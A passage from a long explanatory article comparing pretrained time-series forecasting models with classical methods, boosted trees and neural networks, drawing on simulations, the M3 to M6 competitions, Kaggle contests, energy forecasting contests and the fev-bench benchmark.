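Simple smoothing has 3 parameters, counting the noise variance, and the simplest version with an additive 12-month season has 15. With 24 observations, the two penalty terms add up to 7 for simple smoothing and 90 for the seasonal version. The seasonal version is therefore selected only if it reduces the squared error about thirtyfold. With 48 observations, a little more than a twofold reduction is enough. Automatic ARIMA also chose no seasonal form on 24 observations, and a second implementation, in R, reproduced the failures. The seasonal naive method has no parameters to estimate, so it avoids the problem.

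With four or more seasons, the ranking reversed. Automatic ARIMA's error was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on seasonal ARIMA data and 4 to 12% lower on ETS data. Seasonal naive also beat TimesFM-3 on the seasonal ARIMA series at every length. Giving TimesFM-3 the month as a covariate did not close the gap and raised its error in seven of eight cases.

Theta did worse on these series as the history grew, with a MASE of 1.94 on 48 observations and 4.16 on 200. The seasonal pattern drifts in this process, but Theta estimates one fixed pattern from the whole history, so more data gave a more precise estimate of a pattern the series did not follow.

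On the shortest non-seasonal series, automatic ARIMA lost accuracy mainly because the software had to choose how many lags and past errors to include. Ebrahim and colleagues also ran an ARIMA that was given the correct numbers and estimated only the coefficients. This version beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 ARIMA cases. With 24 observations, choosing the form automatically increased the error by 10 to 14% on the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes. Forecasters working with real data also have to choose the form, so the automatic version is the fairer comparison for everyday use.

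TimesFM-3 had a small worst-case ratio, but other pretrained models had larger ones. The worst ratio was 2.18 for its predecessor TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, a faster successor of the original Chronos. Automatic ARIMA's worst ratio was 2.22, about the same as the best of these.

Ebrahim and colleagues then repeated the experiment with random parameters for each series, and in some versions with heavier tails and outliers. TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, still below the best classical figure of 2.09 to 2.32. Most of that gap disappeared when the classical methods had to test for a season instead of being given its length. The worst ratios were then 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for automatic ARIMA. ARIMA's ratio fell without any improvement in its forecasts, because seasonal naive no longer had the season length on the shortest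 series, where it had previously produced forecasts that ARIMA could not match.

None of the five hypotheses held in full. Ebrahim and colleagues expected the correct classical family to win, most clearly on 24 observations, but TimesFM-3 was usually ahead on the shortest series. They also expected TimesFM-3 to beat every classical method where none had the correct form, but it did so only in some of those cases. They thought the average of classical forecasts would be its hardest opponent, but automatic ARIMA was harder to beat. On the series with changing variance, TimesFM-3 and the classical methods tied on point forecasts as expected, but only automatic ARIMA's prediction intervals were too narrow. The researchers had also expected 80% intervals from both to cover too little in general, but TimesFM-3's average coverage was close to 80%.

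### Intermittent demand, intervals and longer horizons

The intermittent process is the same as the café's bread orders. TimesFM-3 beat the general classical methods on MASE by 22 to 27%, but a forecast of zero for every period had a MASE of 0.67 to 0.72, depending on the length, against 0.68 to 0.78 for TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3's default forecast is its median, which is near zero here, so a shop that set its stock by it would keep running out.

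Using the average of TimesFM-3's quantiles instead removed most of the bias. Its squared error was then about the same as that of the historical average or Croston's method, a standard technique for intermittent demand. Its pinball loss was 0.288 to 0.325, better than the 0.341 to 0.380 of the classical models, whose Gaussian intervals include negative demand. Quantiles of the past values did slightly better at every length, at 0.282 to 0.314. Orders in this process are independent from one period to the next, which is the easiest case for this simple method. A learned model might help more if demand came in clusters.

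TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered between 80 and 83% of outcomes on average at each length, but coverage ranged from 58 to 92% across individual combinations of process and length. Its typical deviation from 80% was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for automatic ARIMA and 10.1 for automatic ETS. The difference was clearest on the series with a jump in level. The jump inflated the classical models' estimates of the noise, so their intervals covered 97 to almost 100% of outcomes, while TimesFM-3 covered 83 to 89% with intervals about half as wide.

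TimesFM-3's advantage shrank at longer horizons. When Ebrahim and colleagues regenerated the series with 48 future values, TimesFM-3 still had the smaller worst case up to step 24, but automatic ARIMA had the smaller one from step 25 to 48 (1.41 against 1.80, excluding the S-shaped growth process).

With 200 observations of that process, the series had already flattened near 200 when the forecast began. TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 by the last step, TimesFM-2.5 to 98 and Chronos-2 to 146. Over the 48 steps, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 8.37, against 2.51 for automatic ARIMA and 1.11 for seasonal naive. The experiment can't show why the pretrained models forecast a decline, but anyone using them for long forecasts should compare their output with the recent level of the series.

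TimesFM-3 took about 47 milliseconds per series on an ordinary processor, compared with 2,370 for automatic ARIMA and 107 for automatic ETS. However, the licence for TimesFM-3's weights prohibits commercial use, so a business would need separate terms or another model.

### Simple trends and leading indicators

Other experiments generate series with one elementary pattern at a time to find out which patterns a model can follow. SynTSBench contains series with a single trend, a single cycle, known dependence between values, or a known link between two series. Tan and colleagues trained 15 networks on these series and compared the networks' errors with the lowest possible errors.

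On series from an ARMA(1,1) process (ARIMA without differencing), a fitted ARIMA had a mean squared error of 6.09. The networks' errors ranged from 6.47 to 9.96, and the best network, DLinear, was a linear model. Forecasting the average gave an error of 8.71. On random walks, the naive forecast had an error of 5.38, the best network 5.51 and the worst 84.5. The networks did not improve on a simple method that already suited the data, and a poor choice of network could greatly increase the error.

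The models followed smooth trends and sine waves closely, and DLinear's errors on sine waves were almost zero. All 15 did poorly on square waves, which jump between two values at regular intervals, although the pattern is perfectly predictable.

Some failures came from rescaling the input data. In one test, a triangle wave rose and fell between −1 and 1 over 400 steps, and the networks received 96 steps at a time. Only the level of the series could show that a turn was near. Most networks lose this information because they rescale each input window to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Only TSMixer, one of three networks without rescaling, forecast the turn accurately. When Tan and colleagues removed the rescaling from another network, iTransformer, its forecasts improved greatly. The same problem would arise in forecasting a bakery's sales as they approached its baking capacity,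 because only the absolute number of loaves would show that growth was about to stop.

Pretrained models' errors varied even more by pattern. On noiseless trends, the original Chronos had a mean squared error of 0.0002, Moirai (a pretrained transformer from Salesforce) 0.93 and TimeMoE 31. On cycles, TimeMoE had the lowest error of the three at 0.06, followed by Chronos at 0.53 and Moirai at 1.35. A model's average error across patterns would be a poor guide to its error on any one of them.

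Adding noise changes the results for trends. Cherifa (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, generated series with a known trend, seasonality and noise, and compared the slope of each forecast with the true slope. Forecasts from a small version of Chronos-Bolt had 80% of the true slope when the trend was linear and 36% when it was exponential, while ETS forecasts had 102% and 98%. When the trend flattened out, ETS forecasts had 134% of the true slope and Chronos-Bolt forecasts had 49%.

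Undershooting a trend can be the right response to noise. Suppose slopes across many series average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 loaf a month, and each slope is estimated from a short history with a standard error of 0.5. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error then uses only $1^2/(1^2+0.5^2) = 80\%$ of the estimated slope. In Cherifa's experiment, Chronos-Bolt had the lowest error on series with no trend, where ETS extended slopes that did not exist.

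Cherifa found the same pattern in 36 real series. On the half with weaker trends, the average MASE was 0.98 for Chronos-Bolt and 1.67 for ETS, though much of that gap came from two data sets on which ETS failed badly. On the half with stronger trends, the figures were 1.39 and 1.64, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Leading indicators, which are series that move before the target does, such as wholesale orders that precede deliveries, are a more serious weakness for users with good covariates. SimpleTimeBench, the suite of 28 artificial processes by Ghoroghchian and colleagues, includes an extreme case in which a covariate is an exact copy of the target shifted in time, revealing its future. This should make otherwise unpredictable random walks easy to forecast, but it reduced Chronos-2's error, relative to repeating the last value, only from 1.02 to 0.98.

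The researchers repeated the test with Nvidia's share price, giving the models the future price as a covariate. As with the river gauges, DLinear improved far more than Chronos-2. Its MASE fell from 11.29 to 4.29, while Chronos-2's fell from 10.56 to 9.90.

The design of Chronos-2 does allow it to use such signals. Further training on series with leading indicators lowered its errors by 17 to 24%. But when Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained it on all the patterns together, it improved only slightly, with gains on some patterns at the expense of others. They suspect a limit in the design, although longer training might have helped.

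Trained networks can miss leading indicators simply because they process each series separately. In SynTSBench, one series was random noise and a second copied it 48 steps later. Networks that combine the two series, such as TSMixer and TimesNet, roughly halved their error on the copy when forecasting 96 steps ahead. Networks that process each series separately, such as PatchTST, gained nothing.

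The training data may explain some of the pretrained models' behaviour. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examined the training data of two of these models and estimated that almost half of the data sets follow cycles, such as daily or weekly ones. The examples of synthetic training data also tended to be cyclical. Both models had trouble with some other patterns, and they tended to overestimate how long the effects of past values last when those effects faded quickly.

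SynTSBench, SimpleTimeBench and the TimesFM-3 study all leave out tree ensembles, so their results don't help in choosing between a pretrained model and boosted trees.

### Whether real series resemble the generated ones

How models rank in a simulation depends on the processes its designers chose. Ebrahim and colleagues compared their generated series with 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition on four features: predictability, trend strength, seasonal strength, and correlation between successive changes. Only 48.5% of the M4 series had a close match among the generated ones. Generating the series with random parameters raised the share to 75.8%. The M4 series had stronger trends than the generated ones, and none had intermittent demand.

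Generated series were of little use for choosing a model, even when they closely matched the real ones. For each M4 series, the researchers used the ten most similar generated series to predict whether TimesFM-3 or automatic ARIMA would do better. These predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with the actual results and were no better than a constant guess.

The real M4 series also produced a different ranking. Over up to three forecast origins, the average MASE was 0.914 for TimesFM-3, 0.923 for automatic ARIMA and 0.907 for the average of classical forecasts, with no significant differences. ARIMA no longer had a clear lead on long seasonal series. On the competition's official test period, TimesFM-3 was level with the entries that finished fifth to seventh in 2018 and behind the best four. Leakage may have helped it, since nobody can fully rule out that its training corpus included M4 data.

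When Ebrahim and colleagues cut the M4 histories to 24 months, TimesFM-3 had a lower error than automatic ARIMA (1.046 against 1.175), much as in the simulation. But seasonal naive, the safe choice on short generated series, was the worst method, at 1.306. Many real series lack the strong seasonality of the generated seasonal series.

A leakage-free test on real data used 101 monthly US economic series, with forecasts for January 2025 to June 2026 made from the preceding 20 years. The documented training data of TimesFM-3 end in 2023. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, followed by TiRex and the average of classical forecasts at 0.556, with TimesFM-3 at 0.607. Only seasonal naive was significantly worse than TimesFM-3. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average error because it extended a recent movement much too far, such as the 2024 cut in short-term interest rates.

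## Forecasting competitions

In a forecasting competition, the organisers publish the history of a set of series, hold back the outcomes and score the forecasts that entrants send in. Entrants therefore can't adjust their models to the outcomes. Each method is also run by people who want it to win, while a research team that runs every method itself, as in the experiments above, may be expert in one and leave another on its default settings.

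The best known forecasting competitions are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that simple exponential smoothing beat the more complex ARIMA models in the first one. M2 let five participants adjust their forecasts using inside company information, but the adjustments did not help. M3, in 2000, had 3,003 series, and the most accurate method was Theta, another simple method.

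### Networks against classical methods on the M3 data

One automated neural network entered M3 and finished in the middle of the field. In a later contest on part of the same data, none of the 22 neural networks and related methods beat Theta. For *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (2018), Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos ran eight classical methods and ten learned ones themselves on 1,045 monthly M3 series, holding back the last 18 months of each for testing.

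The main accuracy measure was sMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 110 for an outcome of 90 therefore has an error of 20%. For forecasts one month ahead, the six most accurate methods were all classical. ARIMA's sMAPE was 1.24 points lower than that of a small feed-forward network, one of the best machine learning methods. The network was only 0.19 points better than Naive 2, which adjusts for the season and repeats the last value.

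The design explains much of this. Each network was trained on a single series of about a hundred months. A network with five past months as inputs had 11 hidden units and therefore 78 parameters, far more than a short, noisy series can support.

In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (2022), Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues repeated the test with larger networks trained on all the series together. None of the four types of network had a lower average sMAPE than ETS (11.25 to 11.51, against 11.17). But the median forecast of 200 networks, 50 of each type, had an sMAPE of 10.41, against 10.97 for the median of ARIMA and ETS. On all 3,003 series the gain was 5.9%.

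The networks' combined forecast was 8.1% worse than the classical pair one month ahead but 8.4% better 18 months ahead. ARIMA and ETS software usually picks parameters that minimise the one-step error, while these networks learned from errors over the whole horizon. To test whether this explained the pattern, the researchers refitted an exponential smoothing model on its 18-month error. Its long-range forecasts improved and its short-range ones got worse, so part of the apparent difference between model families comes from the training target.

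The networks took 20,680 minutes (about two weeks) to train and run, compared with 78 minutes for ARIMA and ETS together. Tuning took roughly another 7,300 hours.

### M4 and the hybrid that won it

The M4 competition, held in 2018, had 100,000 series, sampled at frequencies from yearly to hourly, and no covariates. Bojer and Meldgaard note in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (2020) that the M4 organisers excluded series with gaps or intermittent demand. Most of the series were short, and they came from unrelated businesses and economies.

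The benchmark to beat in the M4 competition was Comb, the average of three versions of exponential smoothing. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly classical forecasts. The six pure machine learning entries all did worse than Comb, and only one of them beat Naive 2. But the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network. According to *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020), his sMAPE was 9.4% below Comb's and 19.3% below Naive 2's. The sixteen entries that beat Comb did so by 4.5% on average.

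Smyl's hybrid starts by smoothing each series. For monthly data, with a level $\ell$ and a seasonal factor $s$ for each month, the updates are

$$\ell_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+12} = \gamma\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\gamma)\,s_t$$

These are ordinary exponential smoothing formulas with the trend left out. The program then divides recent values by the latest level and by their seasonal factors, takes logarithms, and passes them to the recurrent network along with the type of series (finance, industry and so on). For each future month, the network outputs a ratio $r_h$, which says how far the series should be above or below its current level once the season is removed. The forecast puts the pieces back together:

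$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t \times s_{t+h} \times r_h$$

Suppose a shop's level is 200 at the end of November and its December factor is 1.5. Its values for the last three months, divided by the level and each month's seasonal factor, were 0.94, 0.97 and 1.01. The network was trained on many series that climbed like this, and it outputs 1.04 for December. The forecast is 200 × 1.5 × 1.04 = 312. A shop a hundred times larger with the same pattern gives the network identical inputs, so the network can learn the same thing from both shops.

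Training adjusts all the hybrid's parameters together. Each monthly series has 14 parameters of its own (two smoothing weights and 12 starting seasonal factors), while all series of the same frequency share the network's weights, so the model is partly local and partly global. Exponential smoothing estimates the level and seasonality, which can be estimated reliably from a single series. The network replaces the straight or flattening trend line with a trend based on how long growth tends to last in thousands of other series. Smyl also averaged the forecasts of several such models.

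The runner-up used boosted trees (XGBoost) to weight the forecasts of eight other methods, seven of them classical, based on features of each series. The top two entries also produced very accurate 95% prediction intervals.

Six entries are too few to show what pure networks could do on this data. N-BEATS, a network of stacked blocks that Oreshkin and colleagues designed soon afterwards, had an error 3% lower than the hybrid's on the same series, although the outcomes were public by then. The margin over simple methods was also narrower than the headline suggests, since the median of four classical methods placed sixth, about level with TimesFM-3's result in 2026.

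### The Kaggle competitions before M5

Companies have run contests on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete for prizes. Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six of them and compared each winner with the better of two baselines, naive and seasonal naive.

| Competition | Series | Winning method | Error below baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales (2014) | 3,331 | Classical time-series models | 27% |
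| Walmart in stormy weather (2015) | 255 | Regression | 30% |
| Rossmann drugstores (2015) | 1,115 | Boosted trees | 74% |
| Wikipedia page views (2017) | about 145,000 | Recurrent networks | 27% |
| Favorita groceries (2018) | about 210,000 | Boosted trees and networks | 60% |
| Recruit restaurants (2018) | 821 | Boosted trees and networks | 27% |

The 2014 winner first removed noise from each department's sales by keeping only the patterns shared across stores, then applied exponential smoothing and ARIMA. One of his models would have won without being averaged with the others. The third-placed entry, a weighted average of the two closest weeks of the previous year adjusted for growth, was only 4% behind. XGBoost did not exist when the contest took place, so the results don't show how classical methods would compare with boosted trees on the same data.

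The change came with the Rossmann competition. The winner gave XGBoost moving averages of past sales by store, weekday and promotion, and counters for the days before and after each holiday. He used a linear regression to correct for the trend, since trees can't extrapolate one. The best entry that relied mainly on ARIMA and exponential smoothing came 26th, 11% behind the winner, and it also used XGBoost to model what those methods missed.

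Neural networks did best on the Wikipedia data, which had a great many series and no useful covariates, and took six of the top eight places. The restaurant data had less than a hundredth as many observations. There, recurrent and convolutional networks were about 2% behind the winner. A Kalman filter, a classical method that updates its estimates after each observation, did almost as well, at 2.4% behind.

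Before M5 began, Bojer and Meldgaard predicted that boosted trees and neural networks trained across series would outperform the classical benchmarks. They also expected data on prices, promotions and holidays to improve the forecasts.

### M5

M5 took place on Kaggle in 2020. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten US stores, with prices, holidays and the days on which customers could use food assistance benefits. Entrants forecast the next 28 days for 30,490 combinations of product and store. The organisers summed these forecasts at 12 levels, from single products to total sales, which made 42,840 series in all. They scored each series by RMSSE, weighted it by recent revenue, and counted the 12 levels equally.

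Of the 5,507 teams, 36% beat the seasonal naive forecast and 7.5% beat the best benchmark, exponential smoothing fitted to each product in each store. The winner, YeonJun Im, was a South Korean undergraduate with little forecasting experience. He trained 220 LightGBM models on the sales of different stores, categories and departments. Half of the models forecast recursively and half directly, and each forecast was the average of six models. In his own tests, the recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable, so he kept both.

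The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, gave LightGBM only prices and calendar information, with no past sales. He then scaled its forecasts to match those of N-BEATS at the higher levels, so the trend came from the network. An average of 43 DeepAR-type recurrent networks came third. The table shows the weighted errors, where lower is better.

| Method | Total sales | Department in a store | Product in a store | Average of 12 levels |
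|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1st) | 0.199 | 0.573 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| Boosted trees and N-BEATS (2nd) | 0.186 | 0.594 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
| Recurrent networks (3rd) | 0.236 | 0.600 | 0.875 | 0.536 |
| Exponential smoothing per product | 0.426 | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.560 | 0.888 | 1.176 | 0.847 |
| Organisers' global network | 0.882 | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.961 |
| Organisers' global random forest | 1.062 | 1.089 | 0.932 | 1.065 |

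The winner's average error was 22.4% below that of exponential smoothing, but nearly all of the gain came from the higher levels of aggregation. The gain was 53% on total sales and only 3% on single products in single stores. The top 50 teams gained an average of 40% on total sales and about 3% on the three product levels. Daily sales of one product in one store are mostly zeros and small numbers, and much of their variation is chance. The winning method would have been of little help in deciding how much of one product to send to one store, at least on this measure. On single products, the recurrent networks were slightly better than the trees.

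### Why trees did better in M5 than in M4

M5 supplied covariates, which help every model family, and M4 did not. Adding promotions and events to the organisers' exponential smoothing model for total sales reduced its average error by 6%, and adding them to ARIMA reduced its average error by 13%. The benefit was largest for total sales, where the exponential smoothing model's error fell by 25%, and disappeared for single products. But covariates suit trees especially well, because trees learn interactions without the modeller specifying them.

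Some covariates do not improve forecasts. *Forecasting* notes that covariates added nothing in a 2011 tourism contest. In the Kaggle contests, promotions and holidays were useful, but weather and economic variables helped little, even when entrants had the actual values instead of forecasts.

The series in M5 were also related. They covered the same dates and stores, so a price cut in one store could help forecast sales in another. M4's series were not aligned in time, and its entrants could share only general shapes across series, such as the way growth tends to flatten. Length also mattered, as M5 gave entrants up to 1,913 days for each of 30,490 series, or as many as 58 million rows, enough to estimate thousands of tree leaves. Some M4 series had little more than three full seasons.

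Data sharing and a flexible model were not enough for accurate forecasts. The organisers' random forest and feed-forward network (the last two rows of the table) each learned from all the products, but their only inputs were the past 14 days of data and two summary statistics, with no prices or calendar information. Both did worse than seasonal naive. Trees and networks were at both the top and the bottom of the table, so how people used them mattered more than which of the two they chose.

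Januschowski and colleagues, who work on deep learning forecasters at Amazon, had expected networks to do best on data like these. They attribute the trees' success in M5 largely to how little attention boosted trees need. None of the top M5 teams reported changing the LightGBM code, whereas Smyl's M4 hybrid needed highly customised software. Entrants could spend their time on inputs, and useful inputs are easier to copy from a discussion forum than components of someone else's network. One team came 59th with LightGBM and minimal work on its inputs. Experts could match the trees with a network, as the third-placed team did, but this took more effort.

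All these conditions changed at once between M4 and M5, so comparing the two contests can't show how much each condition contributed. Both contests predate pretrained forecasting models, which need little tuning.

### Averaging forecasts

Averaging has helped in every M competition, whichever family was ahead. The reason is simple arithmetic. If $k$ models are equally accurate, with error variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between the errors of any two, the variance of their average error is

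$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If equally accurate models have errors with a correlation of 0.8, averaging two of them lowers the root mean squared error by 5%, averaging six lowers it by 9%, and no number of models can lower it by more than 11%. Most of the gain comes from the first few models. The gain is larger when the errors are less correlated, and with a correlation of 0.5, averaging two models lowers the error by 13%. This favors combining a tree model with a network, or either with ETS, over adding a tenth version of LightGBM.

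The M5 results fit this account. An equally weighted average of five entries, each the best on at least one level, was 2% more accurate than the winner, though nobody could have known beforehand which five to pick. In the Rossmann contest, averaging several XGBoost models improved on the best single one by about 5%. Bojer and Meldgaard suggest that a company would often do better to run the best single model, because averaging multiplies the computing and maintenance for a gain of a few per cent. The case for averaging is strongest when the models need little of either, as with ARIMA and ETS.

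### How much weight the M5 result can bear

In a competition with thousands of entrants, the winner is partly lucky. Among 50 equally skilled teams whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2%, the best would typically finish about 4.5% ahead of the average. The top five M5 scores were within about 3% of one another, so their order is poor evidence that trees are better than networks. Luck on this scale can't explain the gap to exponential smoothing, which all of the top 50 teams beat by at least 14%.

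Trees also had the advantage of being popular. The organisers could obtain descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 methods, and most of those 17 used LightGBM. Nobody knows how many of the other teams tried networks, so the M5 results don't provide a success rate for either family. They do show that a skilled person could win with LightGBM, and that many people chose it when money was at stake.

The rankings also depend on the scoring rule. Every level counted equally, so the single series of total sales had as much influence on the score as all 30,490 product series together. The test also covered just four weeks. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 methods on every series and averaged the ranks, the winner came 13th and the runner-up 47th. Exponential smoothing had a better average rank than the runner-up and eight others. A retailer that cares equally about every product would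 have chosen a different method, and might have kept exponential smoothing.

M5 covers one retailer, but the Kaggle contests extend the result to a drugstore chain, a grocer in Ecuador and Japanese restaurants. But they all involve daily sales or visits with informative covariates, so they offer little support for using trees on a short yearly series.

### Energy and live competitions

In energy forecasting, *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the highly ranked wind and solar entries in the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions used variants of gradient boosting and quantile regression. Every winning solution in ASHRAE's Great Energy Predictor III, a contest to predict buildings' energy use, also included boosted trees.

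*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that was stricter because it was live. Each morning for three months, teams forecast the next day's output of a large British offshore wind farm and the solar panels of eastern England, giving nine quantiles for each half hour. The outcomes had not happened yet, which ruled out leakage. Of the 66 teams that took part, 24 finished.

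The winning team had an average pinball loss of 22.18 megawatt hours. It fitted separate CatBoost models for wind and solar and for each of three weather forecasts, changing only the number of trees from the default settings. It then combined the results with linear quantile regressions. The runner-up scored 23.18. The third team, at 24.64, used no trees and fed the output of its own AI weather models into neural networks. *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025), by the student team that came fourth with 25.16, describes its entry, which used boosted trees and only the weather data that the organisers supplied.

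Next-day wind forecasting mostly involves converting predicted wind speeds into megawatts, a tabular problem that suits trees. The winners estimated that adding a third weather forecast cut their error by 8%, close to their 10% lead over the neural networks in third place. Most teams in the contest, including weaker ones, used boosted trees, so the choice of model family did not determine the ranking among them.

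The live format also exposed the difficulty that all learned models have with conditions absent from their training data. A month before the contest, a cable fault cut how much power the wind farm could export, and the training data contained no similar period. The organisers' benchmark did not account for the fault and performed extremely badly, while the winners capped their forecasts at the capacity given in public outage notices. Teams that forecast wind separately adapted more easily than those that forecast the combined total. No team foresaw the seven hours in March when the wind farm stopped generating because prices were negative.

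In M6, another live contest, past values were of little help in forecasting. Teams forecast how 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank against one another over the next four weeks (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). They gave the probability that each would land in each fifth of the ranking, and repeated this twelve times from March 2022. Only 23% of teams beat the forecasting benchmark. Filip Staněk, the overall winner across forecasting and investment, used a neural network that generates the parameters of smaller forecasting models. Teams' forecasting ranks explained only about 10% of the variation in their investment ranks.

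## Public benchmarks and pretrained forecasting models

A public benchmark is a fixed set of forecasting tasks whose data, including the outcomes, anyone can download. Researchers can test a new model on it within days and compare it with earlier ones, so most of the evidence on pretrained forecasting models comes from benchmarks. But benchmarks lack two safeguards that competitions have, because developers can obtain the outcomes before they train their models, and a single team usually runs every method, including those it has little reason to tune.

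### The dispute over simple baselines

Until about 2023, researchers tested most new forecasting networks on the same few data sets, such as electricity use, road traffic and exchange rates. Elsayed and colleagues compared XGBoost with eight models, most of them neural networks, from leading conferences of 2016 to 2020 on nine data sets. On the hourly electricity data, XGBoost with a window of past values had an error of 126. TRMF, which reduces all the series to a few shared patterns, had an error of 136, and the neural networks DARNN and LSTNet had errors of 404 and 1,095. In the tests without covariates, XGBoost did worse than its rivals only on road traffic.

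Earlier papers made trees look much weaker because they gave the trees covariates for each hour but no past values. Elsayed and colleagues may have weakened their ARIMA baseline in a similar way. They fitted it once and scored it on the whole test week, while XGBoost forecast 24 hours at a time.

Like the 2021 study, *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng et al., 2023) showed that a new network's apparent lead could come from poor baselines. Its linear models, including DLinear, matched or beat elaborate transformers at long horizons on the usual data sets. Those transformers, like the networks in the earlier study, learned from one data set at a time, so neither result applies to today's pretrained models.

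Model rankings also depend on the choice of data sets. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Roque and co-authors that researchers could make 46% of the models they compared look like the best one by picking four favorable test sets.

### fev-bench

The fev-bench benchmark has 100 tasks from 96 data sets, which leaves much less room for such selection. Twenty-six of the data sets cover energy, 20 retail and 20 cloud computing, and the rest cover economics, health, transport and nature. Models can use covariates in 46 of the tasks. Shchur and colleagues ran 21 models with rolling origins and scored each model on each task by its error relative to a seasonal naive forecast.

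The table gives skill scores in percent, and the running time for 100 series, including any training.

| Model | Type | Quantile forecasts | Point forecasts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 47.3 | 35.5 | 0.8 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 42.6 | 30.0 | 0.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 42.2 | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| TFT | Network trained on each task | 32.2 | 20.5 | 829 |
| DeepAR | Network trained on each task | 29.1 | 17.5 | 1,114 |
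| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 23.0 | 23.7 | 30 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 21.0 | 21.7 | 3 |
| Automatic ARIMA | Parametric | 21.3 | 11.6 | 20 |
| Statistical ensemble | Parametric | 20.7 | 16.4 | 147 |
| Automatic ETS | Parametric | −26.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) combines recurrent layers with attention. The statistical ensemble SCUM combines several classical forecasts and placed sixth in the M4 competition.

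Skill scores compare each model's error with that of seasonal naive, so they can also be used to compare two models. Chronos-2's typical error on quantile forecasts was 22% below TFT's, 32% below CatBoost's and 34% below the ensemble's. On point forecasts it was 15% below CatBoost's and 23% below the ensemble's. To check whether the lead depended on a few tasks, Shchur and colleagues recalculated the scores on 1,000 random resamples of the 100 tasks. Chronos-2 stayed significantly ahead of every other model, while the difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 was not significant.

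CatBoost beat TFT on point forecasts but trailed it by nine points on quantile forecasts. Most models score about ten points higher on quantiles than on point forecasts, probably because the seasonal naive baseline gives poor quantiles. The tree models' scores hardly change, so their quantiles must be poor as well. Shchur and colleagues trained the trees recursively, which gives a single path of forecasts, so the quantiles need an additional step. The low score probably reflects that step more than a limit of trees, since forecasters can also train trees directly on pinball loss.

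The tree models also received less work than a competition entrant would give them. The benchmark used a grid search to choose the target and lag transformations, whereas the M5 winner built 220 models for one retailer. The benchmark therefore compares pretrained models with competent automated use of trees, which is what many companies would have in practice.

Shchur and his co-author Ansari also helped develop Chronos-2, so they had an interest in the result. Other teams have since confirmed that Chronos-2 is strong. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) report in *TiRex-2* that their model beat Chronos-2 on 51% of the tasks, essentially a tie, but had a skill score 1.8 points lower.

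### Covariates and running times

Most pretrained models still ignore covariates. Shchur and colleagues ran Chronos-2 with and without them on the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time. Its quantile skill was 47.0% with covariates and 40.9% without, so covariates cut its error by about 10%. They also raised the skill of TabPFN-TS, which treats forecasting as a tabular problem and uses a network pretrained on tabular data, from 34.1% to 42.5%. Forecasting several related series jointly helped far less, raising Chronos-2's skill from 54.4% to 55.0% on the 35 tasks with several targets.

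The gain from covariates varies widely between tasks. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, tested their model t0-alpha in the same way. For German electricity prices, the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output cut the model's loss by 51%. On the Rossmann drugstore data, planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43%. On weekly and monthly M5 sales, prices and calendar events changed the loss by less than 2%. Covariates had not improved forecasts for single products in the competition either. On 11 of the 30 tasks whose covariates are known in advance, t0-alpha did worse with them than without them, by up to 15%.

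Covariates can also lose much of their benefit if they are misaligned in time, for example through a time-zone error. When Meyer, Sole and colleagues shifted the German demand and generation forecasts by 16 hours, the model's loss roughly doubled.

The pretrained models take less time to run, since their users don't have to train them. Chronos-2 needed 0.8 seconds per 100 series, about 180 times less than the statistical ensemble and 1,000 times less than TFT. These times aren't directly comparable, because the pretrained models ran on a machine with a graphics processor and the statistical models and trees on one with 16 ordinary processor cores. They also exclude pretraining, which the developer does once and which took 28 hours on four high-end graphics processors for t0-alpha.

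### GIFT-Eval and the lead of TimesFM-3

GIFT-Eval (Aksu et al., 2024) is the most widely used benchmark for pretrained models. It has 97 tasks from 23 data sets, at frequencies from seconds to years. Models normally forecast each series from its own past, so the benchmark barely tests how well they use covariates. Its main score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of the whole forecast distribution. GIFT-Eval approximates CRPS with pinball loss at nine quantile levels, then divides each model's score by that of the seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement over seasonal naive.

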